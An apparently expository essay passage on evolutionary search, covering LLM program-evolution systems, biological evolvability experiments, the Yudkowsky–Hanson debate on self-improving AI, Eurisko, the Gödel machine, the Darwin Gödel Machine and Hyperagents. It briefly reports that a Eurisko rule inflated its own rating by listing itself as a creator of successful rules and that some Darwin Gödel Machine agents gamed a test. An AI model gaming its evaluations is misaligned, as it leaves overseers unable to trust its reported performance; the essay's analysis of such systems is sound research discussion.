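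The starting point also mattered in the third problem. The original program searched whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may reach the millions. Every method got stuck at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues then removed this program, told the model that the known solution was sparse, and changed the model and the time limit. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's, but the experiment cannot show which change was responsible.

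Other studies do find an advantage for more complex searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system, which also uses islands, outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model which only extends its own attempts rarely produces candidates to which it assigns low probability, even when solving a hard problem requires one. Its search method therefore also combines parts of different attempts, as sexual reproduction combines genes.

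Their other addition is to have the model divide the problem into smaller goals, each with its own test. Let $V_g$ be an attempt's score on the test for goal $g$. If $g$ has $m$ smaller goals $g_1,\dots,g_m$, the attempt's overall score for $g$ is

$$s(g)=\alpha V_g+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s(g_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the main test. Suppose two attempts fail the main test, but one meets three of four smaller goals and the other meets only one. With $\alpha=0.5$, they score 0.375 and 0.125, whereas the main test alone would give both zero. Dawkins's program depended on similar partial credit.

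Adding both parts to ShinkaEvolve raised its average for circle packing from 2.478 to 2.623 over three runs with the same budget. The new system also had higher averages than OpenEvolve and another system, GEPA, on all three geometry problems in the comparison, which did not include independent sampling. Xu and colleagues' best packing, 2.632, is no better than what Gideoni and colleagues obtained by independent sampling with a different model.

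In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used the search to supply examples for training a small model on logic puzzles, and removed each part in turn. Removing recombination lowered performance. Removing the smaller goals, which make the evaluator more informative, lowered it more, to about the level of ordinary training or below.

### What could reconcile the findings

The studies made different comparisons, which explains part of the conflict between them. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve had no clear advantage over simple methods, while Beck and colleagues found that editing the best program beat editing the original. Both findings could be right if keeping a good program helps but elaborate rules for choosing among many programs add little. Xu and colleagues mainly improved the feedback, and better feedback might help a simple search just as much.

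Problems also differ in how many improvements have to build on one another. Suppose a solution needs $m$ improvements, and the model has an independent chance $p$ of making each one. It makes them all in a single attempt with probability $p^m$, so independent sampling takes $1/p^m$ attempts on average. A search that makes the improvements one at a time and keeps each one takes $m/p$ attempts on average. With $p=0.1$, both methods need ten attempts for one improvement. Two improvements take 100 attempts by independent sampling and 20 by stepwise search, and six take a million by independent sampling and 60 by stepwise search.

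This model assumes that each improvement raises the evaluator's score even without the others. It also exaggerates the advantage of cumulative selection for a strong language model, which may write several compatible improvements at once. The advantage should therefore be greatest on problems that the language model cannot come close to solving in one attempt. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive mutations, which suggests that writing it was such a problem.

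Programs sampled independently can also do a lot of trial and selection internally. For circle packing, a candidate program may try many arrangements, improve them step by step and return only the best. Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. If the program already does most of the searching, an evolutionary loop around it has less left to improve. AlphaEvolve uses this internal search on many of its mathematical problems by evolving programs that search for solutions instead of evolving the solutions directly.

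A fair test would run independent sampling, Hill Sampling and a full evolutionary system with the same model, prompt, search space and evaluator. It would repeat each method many times at several budgets, as in the study by Oved and colleagues, and add smaller goals to each method in turn. If the number of dependent improvements explains the conflict, independent sampling should fall further behind on problems that need longer chains, as long as the evaluator can recognise the steps. If the full evolutionary system still does no better than Hill Sampling on those problems, its extra parts are probably unnecessary.

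### Who sets the search space and the evaluator

In most of these systems, people decide what the program may search and how to score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) states that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the user's background information goes into every prompt that asks for new code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A count of the programs the system tried does not include this work.

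FunSearch is a good example of what people contribute. In a related problem, it raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric constructions. The bound then rose to 2.2202. The researchers made the search space smaller and Gideoni and colleagues made it larger, but both used mathematical knowledge to choose a space that contained better solutions and that a program could still search.

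The evaluator can limit a search just as much. Gideoni and colleagues used several systems to design ways of combining language model calls to answer competition questions. The systems chose designs by their accuracy on 30 questions, each asked three times. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, while the accuracy of simple majority votes fell by about 5%. The winning designs also scored lower when tested repeatedly on the original questions, so part of their apparent success had been luck. More rounds of selection with the same noisy evaluator would have favoured more designs that scored well by luck.

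Some systems can change parts of their own setup. AlphaEvolve can let the model revise the instructions in its prompts, and EvoX adapts its search strategy during a run. The system of Xu and colleagues goes further by writing its own smaller goals and, for some mathematics and programming questions, even the main test it uses to choose an answer. It had the best average accuracy in their comparison on those questions. The researchers could measure this accuracy only because they had correct answers or hidden tests that the system could not change.

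A composer can change both the search space and her standard for judging the work as she goes, for example by abandoning the form she started with. AlphaEvolve can find a remarkable solution to the problem it is given, but its user normally decides whether that was the right problem and whether the score measures what matters. Its successes are good evidence that trial and selection with a language model can improve solutions, but much weaker evidence that such a system could keep improving without people to restate its problems and correct its tests.

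## Whether natural selection improves its own way of searching

AlphaEvolve depends on people to choose its search space and correct its tests. Living things had no such help, so if they have become better at evolving, evolution must have caused the improvement. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. According to Pelabon, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2025), biologists have recognised the need to explain it since the 1990s. A process that raises its own evolvability could speed up over time, as an AI might if it improved the way it improves itself.

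### Yudkowsky's claim that the procedure stays fixed

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this. Yudkowsky distinguishes what selection produces, such as cats and butterflies, from the procedure that produces them. A cat is far more complicated than the rule "mutate, recombine, reproduce". Each new adaptation can make others possible, so the products may improve faster and faster. But he compares the procedure to a program that its own products cannot edit, which he calls a "protected interpreter". An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such protected part, so he expects its progress to look very different from the history of life.

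Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, namely cells, DNA and sexual recombination. Recombination can matter a great deal, as in MacKay's model, but Yudkowsky considers such changes rare, and simple compared with the anatomy of a cat.

Hanson reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right that changes to the search procedure matter most, the largest accelerations in the history of life should coincide with them. One list of the main events in the fossil record dates the first cells to 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria to 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus to 1.8 billion, ones that reproduced sexually to 1.1 billion, and animals to 0.6 billion. Hanson counted perhaps two of these five as changes to the procedure, which he considered weak support for Yudkowsky.

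Yudkowsky replied that growth in numbers is the wrong measure. Wolves that hunt better but need more food may replace the old wolves and still end up fewer. He would rather measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change, and how much genetic information a species can maintain. Fossils are poor evidence of either, but researchers can measure the speed of adaptation directly in experiments with microbes.

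### Mutation rates and the long experiment with *E. coli*

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh broth, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the sugar runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations so that descendants can later compete against their ancestors. Fitness in this experiment is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

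The gains have become smaller, but they have not stopped. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two curves that fitted the first 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling at a fitness of 1.70. The other has none:

$$w=(1+0.00515\,t)^{0.095},$$

where $t$ is the number of generations. It gives a fitness of about 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.66 after 40,000. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the nine populations that the researchers could test gained 5.1% on average. The curve without a ceiling predicted 3.9% and the other one 1.3%. Even without a ceiling, the populations would need about 286,000 generations to double the ancestor's fitness, which is nearly 120 years at the experiment's pace.

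The formula also shows how past gains affect later ones. Its rate of increase is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx0.00049\,w^{-9.5},$$

so each time fitness rises by 10%, the speed of further improvement falls by about 60%. A search that fed strongly on its own success would have a positive exponent. The bacteria could still have become better at producing useful variants while the easy improvements ran out. As *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) points out, a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between explanations.

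Some populations did change how they produce variation. According to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, several evolved high mutation rates through defects in DNA repair, and these populations tend to adapt faster. Such a defect can spread even if it doesn't directly benefit the cell that carries it. If one cell in a thousand has a defect that multiplies its mutation rate by 100, about 9% of all beneficial mutations will occur in these cells. Because bacteria in this experiment inherit their whole genome from one parent, a beneficial mutation that spreads in the population spreads the defect too. In a sexual species, recombination would soon separate the two.

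Having more mutations did not help the populations much. In Lenski and colleagues' data for generations 40,000 to 60,000, the three populations with high mutation rates gained an average of 5.9% in fitness and the other six gained 4.7%, with considerable overlap. A higher mutation rate produces more mutations, but each one is no more likely to help. The number of harmful mutations also rises, which limits how high the rate can go.

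After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate, an additive that had always been in the broth but that *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. None of the other eleven populations has done so. When Zachary Blount and his colleagues restarted the citrate-eating population from frozen samples, only samples from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. Earlier mutations had apparently raised evolvability by making the ability easier to evolve, but the benefit of eating citrate cannot explain why those mutations spread, because no cell could eat it yet.

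Strains sometimes win because they are more evolvable. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* describes a study of Lenski's bacteria in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

### A site that mutates where mutation is useful

A high mutation rate across the whole genome is a crude way to become more evolvable. Mutating often at the sites where changes help, and rarely elsewhere, would be better. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey reported that bacteria could also evolve this kind of localized mutation.

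The researchers grew two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken flasks. One form makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once the mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose do well in it. When these mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen, and mat-formers have the advantage again. The researchers started each culture from a single cell of one form and required it to produce a mutant of the other. Each lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose, then three days to produce a mat-former. If a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, so the lineages competed on how reliably they could produce the required mutants.

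One of the four groups of eight lineages died out. In two others, lineages with defective DNA repair took over, and their genome-wide mutation rates rose to 300 and 350 times the earlier level. The last group went through 80 changes of form over 720 days of growth, and one of its lineages evolved a single site that mutated very easily.

The site was in a gene that helps control cellulose production. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence in this gene scrambled everything after it and switched cellulose production on. Losing the copy, or gaining two more, switched production off again. The enzyme that copies DNA tends to slip on repeated sequences, and each extra copy made further slips more likely. With six copies, the site mutated more than 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed normal.

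Once lineages began to use this switch, the proportion that died out at each change of form fell from 26% to 10%. If the risk is the same each time, the chance of surviving ten changes rises from about 5% to 35%. When lineages gave up cellulose, those that used the switch also picked up other mutations in the same round 21% of the time, compared with 6% for those that didn't. The researchers suggest that switching early leaves more time for other improvements to spread. Some of these extra mutations raised fitness, so the switch probably made adaptation a little faster in general.

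The result does not contradict Luria and Delbrück, because the site mutates whether or not the cell needs to change. But the useful mutation is now common because it helped the cell's ancestors, and in that sense the variation has become less blind. This only works for a challenge that recurs.

### What development can store

Selection can also change which traits vary together. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that this lets evolution learn from past environments, and that the same mathematics describes learning in a neural network. This goes further than the match between the replicator equation and Bayes' rule, because selection changes which new variants appear as well as the shares of existing ones.

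A simplified version shows how it works. Let the size of trait $i$ be

$$p_i=\sum_j b_{ij}\,g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the activity of gene $j$ and $b_{ij}$ is the strength with which this gene affects trait $i$. Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if the environment favours a larger trait and $-1$ if it favours a smaller one, and suppose fitness rises with $\sum_i t_ip_i$. Increasing the connection $b_{ij}$ then changes fitness in proportion to $t_i\,g_j$. If the genes have already adapted, so that $g_j$ has the same sign as $t_j$, selection pushes the connection in the direction of $t_i\,t_j$. It becomes stronger when the environment favours both traits in the same direction and weaker when it favours them in opposite directions. This corresponds to Hebb's rule for neural networks, in which connections grow between units that are active together.

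If an animal's surroundings favour long legs in some periods and short legs in others, the selection on leg length cancels out over time. But the product $t_i\,t_j$ for the front and hind legs is $+1$ in both kinds of period, so the connection between them keeps growing. The population has stored the fact that the two lengths should match. Watson uses limbs to show why this helps in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* If each leg varies separately, becoming taller takes several mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If the legs vary together, a single mutation can be an improvement.

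The stored connection between front and hind leg length hinders adaptation if the environment later favours long front legs and short hind legs. A neural network has the same problem when new cases differ from its training examples. Watson's evidence comes from computer models, so it shows that evolution could learn this way, but not how much it has.

### How learning can guide selection

Animals that learn try many behaviours in a lifetime, but their genes do not pass on what they learn. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can still steer evolution, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated the effect with a simple simulation.

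Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes for 20 possible connections in a neural network. A gene can make the connection (1), leave it out (0) or leave it to learning (?). On each of up to 1,000 trials, an organism sets its open connections at random. Only one network is of any use, and we can take it to be the one with all 20 connections. If an organism finds it with $n$ trials left, its fitness is

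$$w=1+\frac{19\,n}{1000}.$$

Organisms that never find the right combination have a fitness of 1. Without learning, an organism needs all 20 genes to be right, and having 19 right is no better than having none. Selection therefore can't favor any organism over another until the one right combination out of $2^{20}$, about a million, turns up by chance. The table shows what happens with learning when all the genes that are not open are right.

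| Open genes | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Learning turns a single fitness peak into a slope, because each additional correct gene makes learning likelier to succeed, and sooner. At the start, half of the genes are open, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong. Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no wrong genes, but they and their offspring have a real chance of success. According to the summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, and the population then stays at about 45% open genes and 55% correct ones.

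Hinton and Nowlan say that some genes stay open because the last few settings are easy to learn. This explanation works for five open genes, since closing them all would raise fitness only from 19.4 to 20. But the 45% that stayed open is nine genes, and closing just one of nine raises average fitness from about 12 to about 15. Chance is probably part of the reason. The population descends from a few early successes and the simulation has no mutation, so once every organism has an open gene at some position, the correct version cannot return.

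Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They thought even a perfect organism would lose its advantage by mating, because its offspring would inherit only part of the combination. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this is wrong. When a perfect organism mates with a random partner, about one in 19 of its offspring is also perfect, but its fitness of 20 gives it enough matings to leave slightly more than one perfect offspring on average. In their simulations of 1,000 organisms without learning, the right combination took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. With 100,000 organisms it took an average of 28 generations, about as fast as with learning.

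Learning therefore reduces the number of births a search needs, but doesn't make an impossible search possible. A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each make up to a million trials per generation, and 100,000 births achieve the same result. On these figures, learning uses fewer resources if a trial takes less than a tenth of what a birth takes, which will often be true of animals. The reduction also depends on the size of the problem. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 trials each, the learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

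Selection can reward a partial solution even without learning. Houghton's organisms cannot learn, but they work in groups of four, and a group succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the right gene. The average number of right genes rises quickly from 6 to 16 and then more slowly. But learning can also slow evolution, as studies cited in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) found. One reason is that an animal that soon learns what it needs gains little from being born with it.

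The simulation assumes that organisms can already learn and can recognise the right network when they find it. It shows that learning could help selection, but not that selection produced learning for this purpose. In 2014 Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. Szathmáry co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other, because evolution could learn through the connections between genes even if learning by animals has not often guided it.

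### Foresight and by-products

Selection does not favor a gene today for a benefit that will come a thousand generations later, so many biologists doubt that it has done much to improve evolvability. Michael Lynch has argued that features that seem designed for evolvability, such as modular development, may result from mutation and chance. Massimo Pigliucci has asked whether evolvability is a product of selection or a by-product of other processes. According to Wagner (2022), the direct evidence was still thin.

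As Barnett and colleagues describe it, the usual reason for these doubts is that a mutation which only increases evolvability brings no benefit now and may be harmful, so chance or selection should remove it. This problem did not arise in their bacteria because each step towards the mutable site had an immediate benefit. Several mutations made the cell read the gene more actively, which restored the form that the cells needed then. This activity made the copying errors more frequent only later. The problem does not arise in Watson and Szathmáry's argument either, because a connection between two genes spreads by improving fitness in the present environment.

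Proteins can become more evolvable as a by-product of selection for something else. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers selected a fluorescent protein strongly for yellow light and then for a new colour. The strong selection had produced proteins that folded more reliably and could tolerate more mutations, so they reached the new colour faster. Reliable folding was already useful before it helped the proteins evolve the new colour.

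A by-product can speed up later evolution as much as a trait that selection favoured for its evolvability. But by-products are less likely to accumulate, because selection does not favour each new one for speeding up evolution further. In the bacteria that Barnett and colleagues studied, the switch did improve step by step, but only because the researchers replaced failed lineages with successful ones. Without replacement, all four groups would have died out early. The researchers call these conditions contrived and expect something similar mainly in disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to escape the immune system and often have such mutable sites. *Synthetic Approaches* is therefore right that evolvability can be more than a by-product, but this does not settle how animal development became modular.

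### How strong the feedback is

Yudkowsky's claim that evolution's search procedure stays almost fixed is too strong if that procedure includes the supply of variation. Lineages have changed in how often they mutate, where in the genome they mutate and which traits vary together, and these changes affected their later evolution. The basic cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance stayed the same. The evidence mostly supports his larger point that evolution lacks strong feedback from better organisms to a better search.

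The mutable site comes closest to a self-accelerating process in these experiments, because each extra copy of the repeat makes another more likely. In the original experiment, however, every lineage that gained extra copies occasionally went back to a single copy. The flasks held so many cells that a lower mutation rate was usually enough to produce the required change. Barnett and colleagues then made the populations thirty times smaller and allowed only one day for each change. Lineages that lost their extra copy died out at the next step, and the survivors ended with eight extra copies on average and as many as sixteen. The acceleration continued only as far as the experimental conditions favored it, and it improved the search for only one switch.

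Hanson made a related point about AI in the debate, writing that a system able to change its own procedure may not know how to change it usefully. A bacterium with defective DNA repair searches differently because it mutates more often, but most of the extra mutations are useless or harmful.

The speed of the feedback depends on the kind of change. A defect in DNA repair can spread through a flask within months, because it only has to accompany one beneficial mutation. The mutable site took about two years of growth to evolve, under conditions that strongly favoured it. Changes that improve the search across many problems have been far rarer. By the dates Hanson used, about 2.7 billion years passed between the first cells and the first sexually reproducing cells with a nucleus.

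## Programs that rewrite themselves by trial and selection

Evolution has rarely changed the way it searches, and cells have no mechanism that searches for such changes. From the start, a programmer can let a program edit the rules or code it uses to search. Researchers tried this decades before language models existed, and two of their designs help explain why today's systems rely on tests.

### Eurisko

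In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics using a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested which concepts to vary and which results looked interesting. AM eventually stalled, apparently because it could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it opened up, as Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Its heuristics could change other heuristics, including the ones for changing heuristics.

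Eurisko's best-known success came in July 1981, at a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Players had to design a fleet of spaceships with a budget of an imaginary trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) counts some fifty factors to consider for each ship. Most of the other finalists entered about twenty ships, each with one huge gun and little armour. Eurisko's very different fleet could destroy such an enemy while losing about a third of its main ships, and it won the tournament. But Lenat had worked on the designs alongside the program, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

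Eurisko had trouble both producing new heuristics and judging them. AM had made small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to the code for one mathematical concept often produced another useful concept. But Lenat and Brown found that the same kinds of change nearly always made a good heuristic useless.

Eurisko also could not reliably distinguish good new rules from bad ones. One rule earned a very high rating by listing itself as a creator of other successful rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's success depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Lenat was therefore part of the evaluator, and the program could not improve for long without him. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery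 Systems* that the generation of automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

### Why proof gave way to testing

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, would need no human judge. Part of the machine works on its current task while another part searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's own hardware and code, its surroundings and the utility $U$ that it should maximise. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved a statement of the form

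$$\mathrm{E}[U\mid\text{rewrite now}]\;>\;\mathrm{E}[U\mid\text{keep searching}].$$

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that making the change is better than waiting, not just that it improves on the present code. The proof search is also part of the code, so the machine can replace it under the same condition.

No method can decide, for every possible edit to a program, whether it is an improvement. Suppose an edit makes a program run another program $P$ before solving its tasks by a better method. The edit helps only if $P$ eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every $P$. This limit alone need not prevent a Gödel machine from improving itself, because the machine could adopt the edits it can prove are improvements and ignore the rest.

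The practical obstacle is more serious. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, point out that even a seemingly useful tool may not help a coding agent, since a tool for running tests that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool helps would require axioms about how a neural network with billions of learned numbers reacts to new instructions. Nobody has such axioms, so a Gödel machine built around a language model would probably never rewrite itself.

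Testing needs no theory of the model, but it sets a lower standard. A version may pass because it was lucky or because the tests happened to suit it. A test also compares it only with versions that already exist. Schmidhuber had himself worked on self-modification by trial in the 1990s. According to Ren and colleagues, his success-story algorithm undid earlier changes to a program's behaviour unless they had led to a lasting increase in how fast it earned rewards.

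### A round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of test tasks that agent $i$ solved, and $n_i$ the number of its offspring that can still edit code. The system picks agent $i$ with a probability proportional to

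$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become a parent. Even an agent that solves 20% and has no working offspring gets 0.05, so the system can return to a line of agents that scored poorly at first.

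A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then receives the parent's code, the log of one failed attempt, the solution the parent proposed and the tests that the solution failed. It has to suggest one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.

The system first tests the new agent on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code. If the agent passes, it attempts fifty more. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, an agent that scores above 40% and ranks in the top two attempts another 140. The system archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score, and discards the rest.

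Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did both the tasks and the editing. The best score rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

The system was also tested on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 tasks used for selection, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full set, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores would tend to exaggerate the gain, although the 50 tasks may also have suited the later agents better.

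SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had selected the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Its audit found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Memorized answers alone don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the same model produced both scores and memorization would have helped the first agent too. Better tools may, however, have helped the model use the answers it had memorized.

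Tests with other models and tasks give a better idea of how general the improvements were.

| Where the best agent came from | Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
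| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run clearly gained improvements that other models could use, and it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved on that benchmark. The agent from the Polyglot run hardly helped the other two models. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot agent's gains of just over one percentage point are too small to support that.

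### How much the self-editing contributed

A coding agent might improve simply because a language model keeps suggesting useful tools. To test whether having the improved agents do the editing mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. They also ran two versions with different rules for choosing the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
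| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor (the first agent makes every edit) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive (always builds on the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed editor, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement did not need self-editing. Better editors may account for the other 11 points. If both scores rest on 200 tasks, this difference has a standard error of about five points, so chance in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all of it. Results can also vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no such repeats for SWE-bench. The full system cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor.

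A more direct measure of editing quality is the share of new agents that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, 51% of the agents produced by the full system could, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. Better editors apparently broke the agents they produced less often, though the comparison is imperfect because the two editors were not working on the same parents.

The archive mattered more than self-editing. Without the archive, all later agents were built on one bad edit, and the score rose by only three points. Always building on the best agent, as Robeyns and colleagues did, avoided this problem but scored about ten points lower than the full system. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, reports that some weak ancestors helped produce later breakthroughs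 and that some agents gamed a test.

### Scores and descendants

If a weak agent can have strong descendants, an agent's own score is a poor guide to its value as a parent. A later system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, is based on this idea. It uses a measure called clade-metaproductivity, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* as an estimate of a lineage's long-term fitness. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

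Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks and has two offspring that solve 38% and 40%. Agent B solves only 35%, but its two offspring solve 47% and 50%. A search that goes by the agents' own scores prefers A to B. A simple estimate of a clade's value pools the results of all its members,

$$\hat C(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}},$$

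which gives 41% for A and 44% for B if every agent attempts the same number of tasks. The rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine only counts an agent's working offspring, so it lowers the chances of A and B equally, although B's offspring are much better.

Biologists distinguish fitness, which is doing well, from evolvability, which is having descendants that do well. Selection can't favor bacteria for how well their descendants will do, because it acts on the cells that exist now. A program with an archive can return to B after B's offspring have been tested. Estimates of evolvability are still uncertain for agents with few descendants, the agents for which they would be most useful to the search.

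### Editing the editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed model to read the failures, so no agent could change how the system decided what to improve. *Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised in November, removes this limit. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can read the archive and earlier results, and it chooses what to change.

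Zhang and colleagues first repeated the Polyglot experiment. The score on the full set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the older system had made. They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking, but in the final test they had to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. With most of the hyperagents' rewards, the robot learned to jump. With rewards from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand, it often learned only to stand tall.

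Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives the median scores on tasks that the search had not used, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0 (0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 (0–0.560) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
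| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 (0–0.510) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. One hyperagent's notes to itself imply that about half the papers in its set were accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Only the last 0.2 or so therefore reflects better judgement. An existing human-written reviewing program scored 0.63.

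The same problem affects the comparison with a fixed editor. Its median score was zero, which suggests that most of its runs never got the format right. The result for robot rewards is more informative, because the starting agent sometimes produced a working answer. Hyperagents did significantly better than the fixed editor on both tasks, but not significantly better than the older system after people had adapted it. Letting the program edit its own editing procedure therefore replaced the work of adapting the system by hand, but didn't clearly improve on the results.

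### Measuring the ability to improve

To find out whether the system had become better at improving, Zhang and colleagues gave old and new editors a fresh task and compared them by a measure called improvement@$k$. Let $M$ be a meta agent, $A$ a task agent and $A_k^*$ the best agent that $M$ produces from $A$ and its descendants in $k$ rounds, judged on a separate validation set. Then

$$\text{improvement@}k=\text{score}(A_k^*)-\text{score}(A),$$

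with both scores taken on tasks that the search has not used. $M$ may not change during the $k$ rounds, so the measure captures how well it improves other agents, not how well it improves itself.

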